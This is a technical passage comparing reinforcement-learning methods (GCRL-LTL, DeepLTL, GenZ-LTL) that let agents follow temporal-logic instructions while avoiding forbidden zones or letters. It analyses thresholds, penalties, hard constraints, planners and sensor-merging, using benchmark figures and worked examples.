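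Even when the alarm is correct, the rule deals with only one forbidden goal and blocks only one action. In LetterWorld, for example, an agent may have a forbidden j above it, a forbidden k to its right, and its goal diagonally up and to the right. "Up" and "right" are then equally good first moves. If the rule selects j as the more dangerous letter, it blocks "up", and the agent moves right onto k. The same can happen with a single forbidden letter, since every letter appears on two squares. In ZoneEnv, the added push makes this less likely, but a push away from a green zone may send the agent into a magenta one.

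The best threshold also depends on the environment. Qiu and colleagues tested six thresholds on avoidance tasks and averaged success rates over 1,000 episodes. The second column below, which is not from their paper, converts each threshold into a distance for a policy that never fails.

| Threshold σ | Steps to the forbidden zone in ZoneEnv | Success rate in ZoneEnv | Success rate in LetterWorld |
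|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 111 | 0.912 | 0.635 |
| 0.85 | 81 | 0.958 | 0.788 |
| 0.87 | 70 | 0.941 | 0.812 |
| 0.90 | 53 | 0.932 | 0.804 |
| 0.92 | 42 | 0.902 | 0.845 |
| 0.95 | 26 | 0.878 | 0.820 |

The threshold is 0.85 for ZoneEnv and 0.92 for LetterWorld. A higher threshold makes sense in LetterWorld because the discount factor is 0.94, so the value drops by 6 per cent with every move. At 0.92, a forbidden letter triggers the rule only when it is one or two moves away. At 0.80, the rule's range is at least three moves, which covers more than half of the board and is probably why the success rate is so low at that threshold.

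The table gives only success rates, so it doesn't show whether the failed episodes were violations or timeouts. Lower thresholds probably produce fewer violations but more timeouts. If so, the best threshold for someone who cares mainly about the prohibition may be below 0.85, though more tasks would go unfinished. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for agents that follow temporal-logic instructions, add that a suitable threshold may vary between formulas. That would weaken the case for zero-shot use, since nobody can tune σ for an instruction the agent has not yet received.

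### Results without training on formulas

The advantage of GCRL-LTL is that it needs little training. The policy has to learn only as many goals as there are propositions, and prohibiting a proposition requires no further training if the agent has already learned to reach it. The planner also accepts instructions that the agent must follow indefinitely, which Vaezipoor and colleagues' LTL2Action cannot handle.

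Qiu and colleagues compare GCRL-LTL with LTL2Action on tasks that LTL2Action trained on and on harder ones. LTL2Action trained on random formulas from the task family throughout, while GCRL-LTL trained without any formulas. Both methods had the pretrained movement skills. The success rates are averages over 1,000 episodes.

| Task | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, several ordered lists of letters to visit | 0.996 | 0.661 |
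| The same, with longer lists | 0.986 | 0.477 |
| ZoneEnv, two goals with one forbidden colour at each stage | 0.958 | 0.934 |
| ZoneEnv, the same with an extra colour forbidden throughout | 0.928 | 0.342 |
| ZoneEnv, four colours to visit in order | 0.926 | 0.060 |

The gap is widest on tasks that forbid nothing or that differ from LTL2Action's training tasks. On the standard avoidance task in ZoneEnv, GCRL-LTL leads by only 2.4 percentage points. Its 0.958 is also the best entry in the table of thresholds, so σ seems to have been chosen on the same kind of task used for the reported result. The fourth row is better evidence for the avoidance rule, because GCRL-LTL still succeeds in 93 per cent of episodes when the second stage of the task forbids two of the four colours. Handling one zone at a time therefore reduced success only slightly in this environment.

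None of these figures is a violation rate. For endless tasks, such as alternating between red and yellow while never entering white, the paper reports how many rounds the agent completed in 1,500 steps, but not how often it entered white. Guo and colleagues counted violations on endless tasks in their benchmark and found that GCRL-LTL broke the prohibition in about half of the LetterWorld episodes.

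In their appendix on limitations, Qiu and colleagues state that the planner doesn't consider the agent's ability to stay safe on the way to a subgoal. This is the planner's main weakness, and Jackermeier and Abate criticize it too. The appendix also notes that the method doesn't report when an instruction is impossible. If the agent is told to reach a place that is both a and b, but the two regions are close together and don't overlap, it goes back and forth between them.

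Qiu and colleagues consider the most important limitation to be that each proposition has to be a goal the policy can pursue. This excludes signals that the agent can't control, such as a traffic light. It also means that a designer using this method to keep a robot away from walls would first have to train it to drive into them, because the avoidance rule needs V(s, g) for every g it forbids, and the agent learns V(s, g) by trying to reach g.

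## Training one policy on whole reach-avoid sequences

In DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate's method, the policy itself learns to avoid. It receives the reach-avoid sequence as input and loses reward during training whenever it produces an assignment from the current avoid set. A proposition can appear in avoid sets without ever being a goal, so a designer can add a proposition for touching a wall without first teaching the robot to drive into walls.

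The policy receives all the steps at once because a later step can affect how the agent should carry out the current one. Jackermeier and colleagues give the example of an agent that must achieve a and then b, when one place to achieve a is a room that locks once the agent is inside. Abate and colleagues built a small grid world around the same problem. The agent must pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench, and one-way conveyor belts commit it to a room before it has the parcel. An agent that knows only about the parcel picks the right room at most half the time. A later prohibition can also affect the current step. If green becomes forbidden once the agent has visited blue, the agent should pick a blue zone that it can leave without crossing green, which requires knowing the next avoid set in advance.

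### Encoding the sequence

A neural network of the usual kind takes a fixed number of inputs, but reach-avoid sequences vary in length and their sets vary in size. DeepLTL compresses a sequence into a single vector as follows:

1. Each assignment a has a learned vector φ(a), which consists of 32 numbers in LetterWorld and 16 in ZoneEnv.
2. For each set A, the program adds up the vectors of its members and passes the sum through a small network ρ, which gives e(A) = ρ(Σ φ(a)), with the sum running over all a in A. The result doesn't depend on the order of the members.
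3. For each step, the program joins the vector of the reach set to the vector of the avoid set.
4. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates a running summary, goes through the steps from last to first. Its final summary represents the whole sequence.
5. A further network combines this summary with the processed observation and outputs the action.

For the earlier formula ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)), the recurrent network first reads "reach {yellow}, avoid {green}" and then "reach {blue} or {magenta}, avoid {green}". Jackermeier and Abate chose this backward order so that the network reads the current step last, because the early steps matter most for the next action. The reach set and the avoid set occupy separate places in the joined vector, so "reach blue, avoid green" and "reach green, avoid blue" give the policy different inputs.

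When Jackermeier and Abate replaced the recurrent network that encodes the sequences with a small Transformer, the average success rate on their six complex ZoneEnv tasks fell from 93 to 77 per cent. The largest drop, from 91 to 46 per cent, was on F blue ∧ (¬blue U (green ∧ F yellow)), which first forbids blue and later requires it. They had expected the recurrent network to do better because it is simpler and the sequences are short, typically 2 to 15 items.

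For an endless task, DeepLTL repeats the loop until the sequence contains exactly k visits to an accepting state, then cuts it off. For GF blue ∧ GF green with k = 2, the policy might receive "blue, green, blue, green". The agent never runs out of steps, because the planner builds a new sequence each time the automaton changes state.

The cut-off can end a sequence too early to enforce a prohibition that never ends. Under F (blue ∧ F yellow) ∧ G ¬magenta, once the agent has visited blue and then yellow, every step outside magenta counts as another visit to the accepting state, so the truncated sequence is complete after about k time steps. Unless k is large, an agent drifting towards magenta would complete the sequence before entering it. To stay out of magenta in the long run, the policy has to rely on what it learned from sequences that take longer to complete.

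### Random sequences and rewards

Training uses no formulas and no automata. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random sequence of n reach-avoid pairs and sets a counter i to 1. After every time step it compares the label L(s) with the sets of step i:

- If L(s) is in the reach set, the counter goes up by one. After the last step, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.
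- If L(s) is in the avoid set, the agent receives a reward of −1 and the episode ends.
- Otherwise, the reward is 0 and the episode continues.

Suppose the sequence is "reach blue, avoid green; then reach yellow, avoid nothing". A robot that reaches blue after 90 steps and yellow after 210 steps in total has a discounted return of 0.998²¹⁰, or about 0.66. If it instead enters green after 40 steps, its return is −0.998⁴⁰, or about −0.92. Once it has reached blue, it can cross green without penalty.

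A training episode ends when any assignment in an avoid set occurs, so every such assignment counts as a failure, even one that would only take the automaton off the planned path.

Jackermeier and Abate train the policy and its value function with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates. Each run lasts 15 million time steps. Since reaching an intermediate goal earns nothing, an untrained agent would almost never complete a long sequence and would get little information from trying. Training therefore follows a curriculum that starts with easy sequences. In LetterWorld it has four stages:

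| Stage | Steps in the sequence | Letters in each reach set | Letters in each avoid set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Up to 2 | Up to 2 |
| 4 | 3 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |

The agent leaves the first stage once it completes 95 per cent of its sequences on average. In ZoneEnv, where the robot also has to learn to steer, training starts with sequences of one or two goals and empty avoid sets. It then adds non-empty avoid sets, still with at most two steps per sequence. The last part of the curriculum has larger sets and pairs such as "reach {green}, avoid every other assignment", which prepare the robot for instructions to stay in a zone.

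To test the curriculum, Jackermeier and Abate trained agents in LetterWorld on random sequences of length 3 from the start. These agents learned more slowly, and their results varied more between training runs. The comparison measured discounted return, which mixes completion, speed and violations, so it doesn't show whether the curriculum makes agents better at avoiding. Jackermeier and Abate didn't repeat the comparison in ZoneEnv, where the order of the stages is more of a concern because the robot first learns to drive straight to its goals and then has to unlearn this when a prohibition applies.

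Real instructions can produce longer sequences than the curriculum contains. In LetterWorld, the agent trained on sequences of at most three steps but still succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes on random tasks with six goals and a different forbidden letter on the way to each. In ZoneEnv, however, Guo and colleagues found that DeepLTL's success rate fell as sequences grew longer. They attribute the drop to sequences unlike those in training, a problem their own method avoids by giving the policy one reach-avoid pair at a time.

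### How the penalty trades safety against speed

A penalty of −1 discourages violations, but the agent still maximises a single number in which a faster finish can make up for some risk. Suppose the instruction is ¬green U yellow in ZoneEnv and the robot has two routes. The safe one takes 400 steps and always succeeds. The other takes 150 steps along the edge of a green zone. With probability p, the robot slips into green at step 75, and otherwise it reaches yellow. With γ = 0.998, the expected returns are

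safe route: 0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.449

risky route: (1 − p) · 0.998¹⁵⁰ − p · 0.998⁷⁵ ≈ 0.741 − 1.601p

The two are equal at p ≈ 0.18. An agent that maximises its return will therefore take the risky route whenever the chance of breaking the prohibition is below 18 per cent. This calculation assumes that the robot follows one of these two routes, that a violation can happen only at step 75, and that neither walls nor a time limit ends the episode first. A trained policy also maximises its return only approximately. More generally, for a safe route of length S, a risky route of length R, a possible violation at step T and a penalty of c, the break-even probability is

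p* = (γᴿ − γˢ) / (γᴿ + cγᵀ)

where the exponents stand for R, S and T. The table varies the example. In the last two rows there is no safe route, so the only alternative to the risk is to wait, which earns 0.

| Safe alternative | Penalty | Risky route pays if the chance of violation is below |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 1 | 4.4% |
| 400 steps | None | 39% |
| 400 steps | 1 | 18% |
| 400 steps | 10 | 3.1% |
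| None, the robot can only wait | 1 | 46% |
| None, the robot can only wait | 10 | 7.9% |

The penalty lowers the risk that the agent will accept from 39 to 18 per cent, and the remaining incentive is small when the detour is short. But if there is no safe route, an agent trained with a penalty of 1 should go ahead even if it expects to break the prohibition in four out of ten attempts. Anyone who prefers an unfinished task to a broken prohibition would want it to wait.

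A larger penalty lowers every threshold, but never to zero, and it makes learning harder. With a penalty of 10, a policy early in training that violates the prohibition in more than about 8 per cent of its attempts gets more reward by standing still, so it may stop moving before it has learned to steer.

Jackermeier and Abate accept the trade-off deliberately, writing that in practice one often prefers a more efficient policy even if it is slightly less likely to satisfy the formula. Their appendix gives an extreme case, adapted from Voloshin and others. One action always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Another has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, and otherwise leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every step. At γ = 0.998, the safe action has a value of about 250 and the risky one about 495.

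Eventual discounting, a scheme from Voloshin and colleagues, would remove the incentive to hurry. It discounts a reward by the number of visits the agent has made to accepting states, rather than by the number of time steps. The safe route in the two-route example would then be better for any p above 0. Jackermeier and Abate prove that a policy that is optimal under this scheme falls short of the best possible probability of satisfying the formula by at most 2 log(1/γ) · O. Here O is the largest expected number of accepting visits on failing runs, over all policies. For ¬green U yellow, O is zero because a failing run never reaches the accepting state, so the loss is also zero. The bound is much weaker for G ¬magenta, because an agent can visit the accepting state thousands of times before it enters magenta.

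The DeepLTL paper describes how to add eventual discounting to its method but leaves the experiments to future work. Training would need sample formulas, and each step of a sequence would carry a flag showing whether it leads to an accepting state.

Guo and colleagues object in general to training with rewards and penalties. They call it ineffective for safety, especially when progress and safety conflict, and replace the penalty with a hard constraint. In their tests, DeepLTL violated the prohibition in 0 to 12 per cent of episodes on finite ZoneEnv tasks and in up to 39 per cent on endless ones. These figures are consistent with the objection, but they don't show that the training method caused the violations, because clumsy steering can also cause them.

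In DeepLTL, the agent learns that it is too close to green only by entering it. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a later method that also trains on reach-avoid sequences, gives the agent an earlier signal through a potential Φ, which rises as the agent gets closer to satisfying the current reach condition and falls as it gets closer to the avoid condition. In the standard form of this technique, each step adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state, so the agent loses reward as soon as it approaches green. Because *PlatoLTL* sets Φ to zero at the end of an episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent may therefore learn faster, but the ranking of the two routes and the break-even point of 18 per cent stay the same.

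### Choosing a sequence at run time

Of the reach-avoid sequences that start from the current automaton state q, DeepLTL picks the one with the highest value from the agent's current state s:

σ* = argmax V(s, σ), over all sequences σ from q

If the chosen sequence begins with a jump transition, the program adds the jump to the available actions. For a robot with continuous controls, the network outputs a probability of jumping along with the motor commands.

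Training penalizes violations, so V(s, σ) depends on the avoid sets as well as the goals. For example, (¬green U blue) ∧ F yellow bans green until the robot has visited blue. Suppose a green zone lies between blue and yellow. If the robot goes to blue first, it can then drive straight through green and finish after 250 steps. If it goes to yellow first, it has to drive around green on both legs and needs 380 steps. For a policy that always succeeds, the two sequences have values of about 0.61 and 0.47, so the planner sends the robot to blue first. GCRL-LTL's weights can't reflect this difference because they ignore prohibitions.

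V is the discounted chance of completing the sequence minus the discounted chance of violating it, so the planner favors speed just as the policy does. It will choose a fast sequence with some risk over a slow, safe one if the fast one has a higher expected return.

Jackermeier and Abate designed an adversarial test for planning with prohibitions. They fixed a layout in ZoneEnv and gave the agents the instruction (¬blue U (green ∨ yellow)) ∧ F magenta. The agent may go to either green or yellow first, but yellow is safer in this layout because of where blue lies. Over 5 training runs with 100 episodes each, DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6 per cent of episodes and GCRL-LTL in 9.2 per cent. GCRL-LTL picked green without considering the ban on blue. LTL2Action has no planner, but its network receives the whole formula, including the ban, and it succeeded in 50.2 per cent of episodes.

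The gap between DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL is too large for tuning to explain. Jackermeier and Abate ran GCRL-LTL in ZoneEnv with a threshold of 0.90. Qiu and colleagues got their best results with 0.85, but using 0.90 on their own tasks lowered performance by less than three percentage points. However, the comparison uses a single layout built to expose a known weakness, and the success rates don't show how many of DeepLTL's failures were violations.

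Jackermeier and Abate's explanation of the result also doesn't quite match their definitions. They write that DeepLTL goes to yellow because it selects the best sequence. But green and yellow both leave only F magenta to achieve, so they lead to the same automaton state and belong to the same reach set. The planner chooses only whether to visit one of these two colours first or magenta first. If the program follows the published definitions, the policy itself chose yellow over green. In that case, the test is good evidence that passing avoid sets to the policy improves its choice of goal, but weaker evidence that comparing sequences by value helps.

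How the policy picks actions at run time also affects avoidance. According to Jackermeier and Abate's code documentation, their evaluations use the mean of the policy's action distribution in ZoneEnv and sample from the distribution in LetterWorld. The agent in LetterWorld can therefore step onto a forbidden letter even when the most probable action is safe.

### Strict negative assignments

DeepLTL removes some assignments from the chosen sequence's avoid sets before passing the sequence to the policy, because the avoid sets also contain assignments that are off the chosen path but harmless or even helpful. For example, the blue-first sequence for (¬green U blue) ∧ F yellow starts with "reach {blue}, avoid {green} and {yellow}", although only green is forbidden.

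Jackermeier and Abate therefore keep only what they call strict negative assignments, those that would cost the agent a lot. Suppose that an assignment would move the automaton from qᵢ to q′. It stays in the avoid set of step i only if

V(s, σ from step i onwards) − max V(s, σ′) ≥ λ

where the maximum runs over all sequences σ′ from q′, and λ is 0.4 in all their experiments. With a smaller λ, the agent sticks more closely to the chosen path.

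In the example, the current plan has a value of 0.61. If the robot visited yellow, only ¬green U blue would remain, with a value of 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82, from the robot's current position. The difference is −0.21, so {yellow} leaves the avoid set and the robot is correctly allowed to cross the yellow zone.

For {green}, the rule runs into a gap. Green leads to the trap, from which no sequence reaches an accepting cycle, so the maximum runs over an empty set. Jackermeier and Abate don't define its value in this case, and the documentation of their code doesn't mention it either. Whether a truly forbidden assignment can drop out of the avoid set depends on what the program uses instead:

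| Value used for a state with no sequences | When the forbidden assignment stays in the avoid set |
|---|---|
| −∞, the usual convention for an empty maximum | Always |
| −1, the return for an immediate violation | When the current plan is worth at least −0.6 |
| 0, the return for achieving nothing | When the current plan is worth at least 0.4 |

Zero would be dangerous because the prohibition would vanish from the policy's input on long tasks. Even for a policy that never fails, a plan is worth less than 0.4 if it takes more than 457 steps in ZoneEnv or more than 14 moves in LetterWorld. The prohibition would also vanish on short tasks whenever the agent had a low chance of success, which is often the case when the prohibition is hard to keep.

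DeepLTL's results on the LetterWorld tasks with six goals suggest that the program doesn't set the trap's value to zero. DeepLTL needed about 25 moves to complete these tasks, so the plan was worth only about 0.21 at the start. With a trap value of zero, the policy would have begun each task without information about which letters were forbidden, and it probably couldn't have succeeded in 95 per cent of episodes. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who builds on DeepLTL should check how their version handles the trap. A safe implementation, such as StructLTL's fixed rule, never removes an assignment that leads to a state without an accepting path, whatever the value estimates are.

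This fix covers only assignments that make the formula logically impossible. For example, an agent heading for yellow might be allowed to enter green but then also have to visit magenta, which it can't reach in the current layout. Entering green would make the task impossible in practice, even though the automaton would still have an accepting path. If yellow is 525 steps away, the current plan has a value of about 0.35 and the plan after green has a value of about 0. The difference is below 0.4, so green is removed from the avoid set.

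The rule can also remove an assignment that undoes progress, because it evaluates both plans from the robot's current position. Under F (green ∧ (¬blue U yellow)), entering blue on the way from green to yellow sends the automaton back to the start. When the robot has just reached green, starting again appears to add no work, since the robot is already in a green zone. The two plans therefore have almost equal values, and the rule removes {blue} from the avoid set. If a blue zone lies on the direct route to yellow, the robot may drive into it, return to green and repeat the mistake.

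## Training on one subgoal at a time with avoidance as a hard constraint

GenZ-LTL, the method of Guo and colleagues, differs from DeepLTL in two ways. Its policy receives only the current reach-avoid pair, not the whole sequence, and its training treats the avoid set as a constraint instead of applying a fixed penalty for each violation.

The argument for making avoidance a hard constraint is that the agent can't make up for a violation later. This is true whenever a violation leads to a trap, but GenZ-LTL's avoid sets can also include prohibitions whose violation is recoverable.

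The argument for giving the policy one pair at a time is that it can then train on every possible pair. In ZoneEnv, a pair consists of one of four colours to reach and any subset of the other three to avoid, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 pairs. Once the policy has trained on all 32, each step of a ten-step instruction is a pair it has already seen. There are 1,024 sequences of two pairs, 32,768 of three and about 10¹⁵ of ten, so a policy that reads whole sequences can train on only a tiny fraction of the long ones and has to generalise to the rest.

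Policies can generalise to longer sequences than they trained on, as DeepLTL did on letter tasks with twice as many steps. Long instructions remain hard even when the policy receives only one reach-avoid pair at a time, because errors still accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, all ten steps of a sequence succeed with probability of about 0.90. In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues found that GenZ-LTL's success rate also falls as sequences get longer and avoid sets get larger.

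Training uses no curriculum. The program lists all feasible reach-avoid pairs and draws one at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it produces the reach assignment and 0 otherwise. After each success, it gets a new random pair and continues from its current state until it violates an avoid set or runs out of time.

### A value function for the worst future violation

GenZ-LTL learns two value functions. V_r(s, σ) is the usual estimate of discounted reward from state s with the pair σ. V_h(s, σ) concerns only the avoid set. At each step a signal h equals −1 if the current assignment is allowed and 1 if it is in the avoid set, and V_h is the largest value that h will take from now on:

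V_h(s, σ) = max h(sₜ), over all future steps t

This value is 1 if any future step violates the constraint and −1 otherwise. With an ordinary return, the agent can offset a violation with enough reward. The construction comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory for finding the states from which a system can stay safe.

A state is feasible for a pair if some policy can keep V_h at or below 0 from there. A robot standing on open ground is in a feasible state. A robot about to slide into a forbidden zone at full speed is not, because braking and steering come too late. Guo and colleagues want a policy π that solves

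maximise E[ V_r(s, σ) · 1{s feasible} − V_h(s, σ) · 1{s not feasible} ]

subject to V_h(s, σ) ≤ 0 for every feasible starting state s and every pair σ

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, where the agent can stay safe, it must, and among the safe policies it should pick the one that reaches the target soonest. Where it can't, it should keep the violation as small as possible.

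Feasibility doesn't require the agent to be able to reach its target. If every route to yellow carries a risk of entering green, the agent can still satisfy the constraint by waiting on open ground. In the earlier example like this, an agent trained with DeepLTL's penalty of 1 would accept a risk of up to 46 per cent. An agent that solved the constrained problem exactly, with V_h as the worst possible outcome, would wait.

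### The multiplier

The program can't solve this problem directly because it doesn't know which states are feasible. It uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight that turns a constraint into a term of the objective. Leaving out the details of the optimisation algorithm, which is a variant of the one DeepLTL uses, training looks for

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[ V_r(s, σ) − λ(s, σ) · V_h(s, σ) ]

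Training updates the policy to increase this expression and the multiplier λ to decrease it. Where V_h is positive, λ grows, and avoidance counts for more in the next policy update. Where V_h is negative, λ shrinks towards zero, and policy updates can focus on speed. The result resembles a penalty whose size changes during training.

A small network computes λ from the state and the pair, so the weight can be high beside a forbidden zone and low on open ground. A single λ for all situations would control only the average violation rate. If a forbidden zone is in the way in one episode out of ten, an average violation rate of 2 per cent could mean that the agent enters the zone in 20 per cent of those episodes.

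The constraint is less strict in practice than the word "hard" suggests. The published algorithm fits V_h by least squares, so where the outcome is uncertain the network learns an average over possible futures. With h equal to −1 or 1, that average is

V_h = 2p − 1

where p is the probability of a violation. This is at most 0 whenever p is at most 50 per cent. Read literally, the constraint therefore excludes only policies that are more likely than not to break the prohibition. In the earlier example with a safe route of 400 steps and a risky one of 150, it would not rule out the risky route at p = 30 per cent, although DeepLTL's penalty would.

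GenZ-LTL's violation rates are far below 50 per cent, so other parts of the training must also discourage violations. One is that a violation ends the episode, which costs the agent the rewards for all later pairs. Another is that λ may stay above zero even where the constraint holds. A builder who wants a stricter limit could change the signal for a safe step from −1 to −m, with m small. The average is then at most 0 only if

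p ≤ m / (1 + m)

For m = 0.01, the limit is about 1 per cent. The margin between safe and unsafe would then be small, so errors in the learned V_h would matter more.

### Merging the lidar readings

Even a single reach-avoid pair can be hard to learn if the policy must work out whether each colour is the target, forbidden or neutral. A direct encoding uses one bit per proposition for the reach assignment and one bit per possible assignment for the avoid set. That makes 4 + 2⁴ = 20 bits for four colours and 10 + 2¹⁰ = 1,034 for ten.

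GenZ-LTL avoids this encoding with what Guo and colleagues call subgoal-induced observation reduction. Once the pair is fixed, the names of the colours no longer matter. The program gives the policy one lidar reading for what it should reach and one for everything it should avoid, along with the robot's speed and similar data.

Suppose the robot has four lidar beams with a range of 5 metres, and three zones lie nearby. The lidar measures each colour separately, so a green zone doesn't hide a blue one behind it. The reach-avoid pair is "reach blue, avoid green and magenta". All distances are invented.

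| Reading | Ahead | Right | Behind | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Magenta | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Merged "reach" | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Merged "avoid" | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The "reach" reading is a copy of the blue one. The "avoid" reading takes the smaller of the green and magenta distances for each beam, which is the distance to the nearest forbidden zone in that direction. The policy receives these eight numbers instead of twelve, with no encoding of the pair. The numbers show a target straight ahead with something forbidden in front of it and to the right, so the robot should go round on the left.

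If the next pair is "reach green, avoid magenta", the green row becomes the "reach" reading and the magenta row becomes the "avoid" reading. The input leaves out blue, so adding more colours doesn't change its size.

The same policy can also handle colours it never saw in training, because a red zone in the avoid set produces the same numbers as a green one. Guo and colleagues raised the number of colours from four to ten without retraining. On tasks with three stages and two forbidden colours per stage, the success rate fell from 96 to 93 per cent, and the violation rate stayed between 2 and 3 per cent.

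The merging rule depends on what the sensor measures. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026), a benchmark that reimplements six of these methods, describes ZoneEnv's lidar signal as weakening with distance. The nearest zone therefore has the largest reading, so the program must take the maximum. Taking the minimum, which is the rule for distances, would erase the green zone ahead of the robot in the example, because magenta has almost no signal in that direction.

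In LetterWorld, the reduction marks each square as reach, avoid or neutral. In general, it works only if the observation splits into a separate part for each assignment and these parts come from the same kind of sensor. A fixed difference, such as one lidar being mounted back to front, is not a problem because the program can undo it. The designer must also supply the merging rule.

The reduction therefore fails for a proposition such as "the robot is moving fast", which no zone lidar can measure, or when the agent observes only its own position, as in FlatWorld. In a more practical example, the Warehouse environment in *Jaxolotl*, the robot perceives vases and crates by lidar, three regions by their direction, and whether it is carrying something by a yes-or-no flag. No simple rule merges "avoid region A" and "avoid carrying a crate" into one reading.

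In such environments, GenZ-LTL can still run using the full observation and an encoded pair, but it loses part of its advantage. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier and colleagues trained both versions ten times and measured success on finite tasks.

| Environment | With reduction | Without reduction |
|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| ZoneEnv | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Robot arm reaching coloured spheres | 1.00 | 0.45 |
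| Warehouse | Not applicable | 0.84 |

On the robot arm, most of GenZ-LTL's success depends on the reduction. These figures show how much the reduction helps the agent finish its tasks, but not how much it helps the agent avoid violations, because they don't separate violations from timeouts.

### An ablation with a forbidden zone in the way

Guo and colleagues tested avoidance more directly in a version of ZoneEnv with one zone per colour. Each instruction was a single reach-avoid step, such as ¬magenta U blue (avoid magenta until reaching blue). They placed the forbidden zone between the robot and its target, so an agent that drove straight to the target would break the prohibition.

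One version of GenZ-LTL kept the constraint but received the encoded pair instead of the merged readings. It was safer than DeepLTL, and the full method did better still.

The second comparison isolates the effect of observation reduction. In the first, the methods differ in more than the constraint, because DeepLTL also reads a whole sequence, trains on a curriculum and encodes its sets differently. Instruction length is unlikely to explain the gap, since DeepLTL's training in ZoneEnv includes sequences of one step. Testing the constraint itself would require training GenZ-LTL twice, once with V_h and λ and once with a fixed penalty, with everything else unchanged.

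### Choosing a subgoal

When the automaton enters a new state, the planner lists the possible pairs and picks the one with the highest score:

σ* = argmax V_r(s, σ) − λ(s, σ) · V_h(s, σ)

The policy then acts on this pair until the automaton changes state. The safety value function affects behaviour during execution only through the choice of pair, and doesn't block individual actions.

Take the earlier formula ¬green U ((blue ∨ magenta) ∧ (¬green U yellow)), which offers two pairs at the start. With invented values, the scores might be:

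| Pair | V_r | Chance of violation | V_h | λ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach blue, avoid green | 0.80 | 10% | −0.80 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| Reach magenta, avoid green | 0.78 | 1% | −0.98 | 0.3 | 1.07 |

The planner picks blue, although magenta is almost as good a target and ten times safer. The reason is that V_h is negative for both pairs, so subtracting λV_h adds to the score, and it adds more where λ is larger. Substituting V_h = 2p − 1 gives

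score = V_r − 2λp + λ

The last term increases the score when the multiplier λ is high, even though training raises λ where avoidance is difficult. If λ were 0.5 for both pairs, this term would cancel out of the comparison and magenta would score higher, 1.27 to 1.20. Using the probability p in place of V_h removes the effect. With the multipliers in the table, magenta would then score 0.78 and blue 0.75.

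The rule also considers only the next subgoal. If blue is close but far from yellow, and magenta is slightly further away but right beside yellow, the planner picks blue. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL compare whole paths, so they can choose magenta.

### Giving up on a subgoal

Some subgoals are impossible in the layout at hand, and the agent often can't tell in advance. GenZ-LTL therefore sets a time limit for each subgoal of

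(1 + ε) · μ

steps, where μ is the longest time that the trained agent needed for any subgoal at the end of training and ε is a safety margin. If μ is 300 and ε is 0.2, the agent gives up after 360 steps. The planner marks that reach assignment as unsatisfiable from the current automaton state and picks the best of the remaining ones. If none remain, it reports failure. A subgoal that belongs to an accepting state is exempt, so the rule doesn't interrupt an agent that has to stay in a zone forever.

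Guo and colleagues tested the rule on ¬yellow U ((blue ∧ green) ∨ magenta) in layouts where blue and green didn't overlap but were both closer than magenta. The value functions usually scored reaching blue and green together above reaching magenta, even though it was impossible. The other methods got stuck because they couldn't abandon that subgoal, whereas GenZ-LTL switched to magenta after a timeout.

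In this test, a designer could have excluded the overlap in advance, as StructLTL does by considering only assignments that occur in the environment. The timeout is more useful when an assignment is possible in general but unreachable in a particular layout. However, it can't distinguish an impossible subgoal from one that takes a long time to reach, so in an arena larger than the one used in training, the agent might give up on a target it was about to reach.

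Guo and colleagues call the switch sound because the agent respects the avoid set during the failed attempt. All pairs from the same automaton state share one avoid set, so the attempt hasn't violated any prohibition that applies to the alternatives. This argument shows only that switching is consistent with the formula. The alternatives may no longer be physically reachable, for example if the robot drove onto a one-way conveyor belt during the attempt.

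### The handover between steps

The main objection to GenZ-LTL is that its policy doesn't receive the next avoid set as input, so it may reach its current subgoal in a state where it can't stay out of that set.

The formula F blue ∧ G (blue → (¬green U yellow)) requires the robot to visit blue and, after any visit to blue, to stay out of green until it reaches yellow. At the start, green is neutral and doesn't appear in the merged readings. If the robot drives into a blue zone at full speed and a green zone lies just beyond the blue zone, the robot completes the step and the planner passes on "reach yellow, avoid green". The green zone then appears in the "avoid" reading, closer than the robot's braking distance.

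The robot's state is now infeasible for the new pair, so the constraint doesn't apply there. The objective only requires the agent to keep the violation small, and because the signal is either −1 or 1, every violation is the same size. The robot could have avoided the problem by slowing down or choosing the other blue zone, but either would have delayed its reward, and nothing in its input gave it a reason to do so.

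Training only partly prepares the policy for moving from one subgoal to the next. Since a new random pair follows every success, the policy can learn habits that help on average, such as not finishing a step at full speed, but it can't learn to choose between two blue zones according to what comes next. The program also never draws a new pair whose avoid set contains the agent's current assignment. This case arises in LetterWorld with the formula F (a ∧ X (¬a U c)), which requires the agent to visit a and then not return to a before reaching c. The agent is therefore standing on a when a enters the avoid set. The prohibition only begins with the next move, but the policy has never encountered this situation in training.

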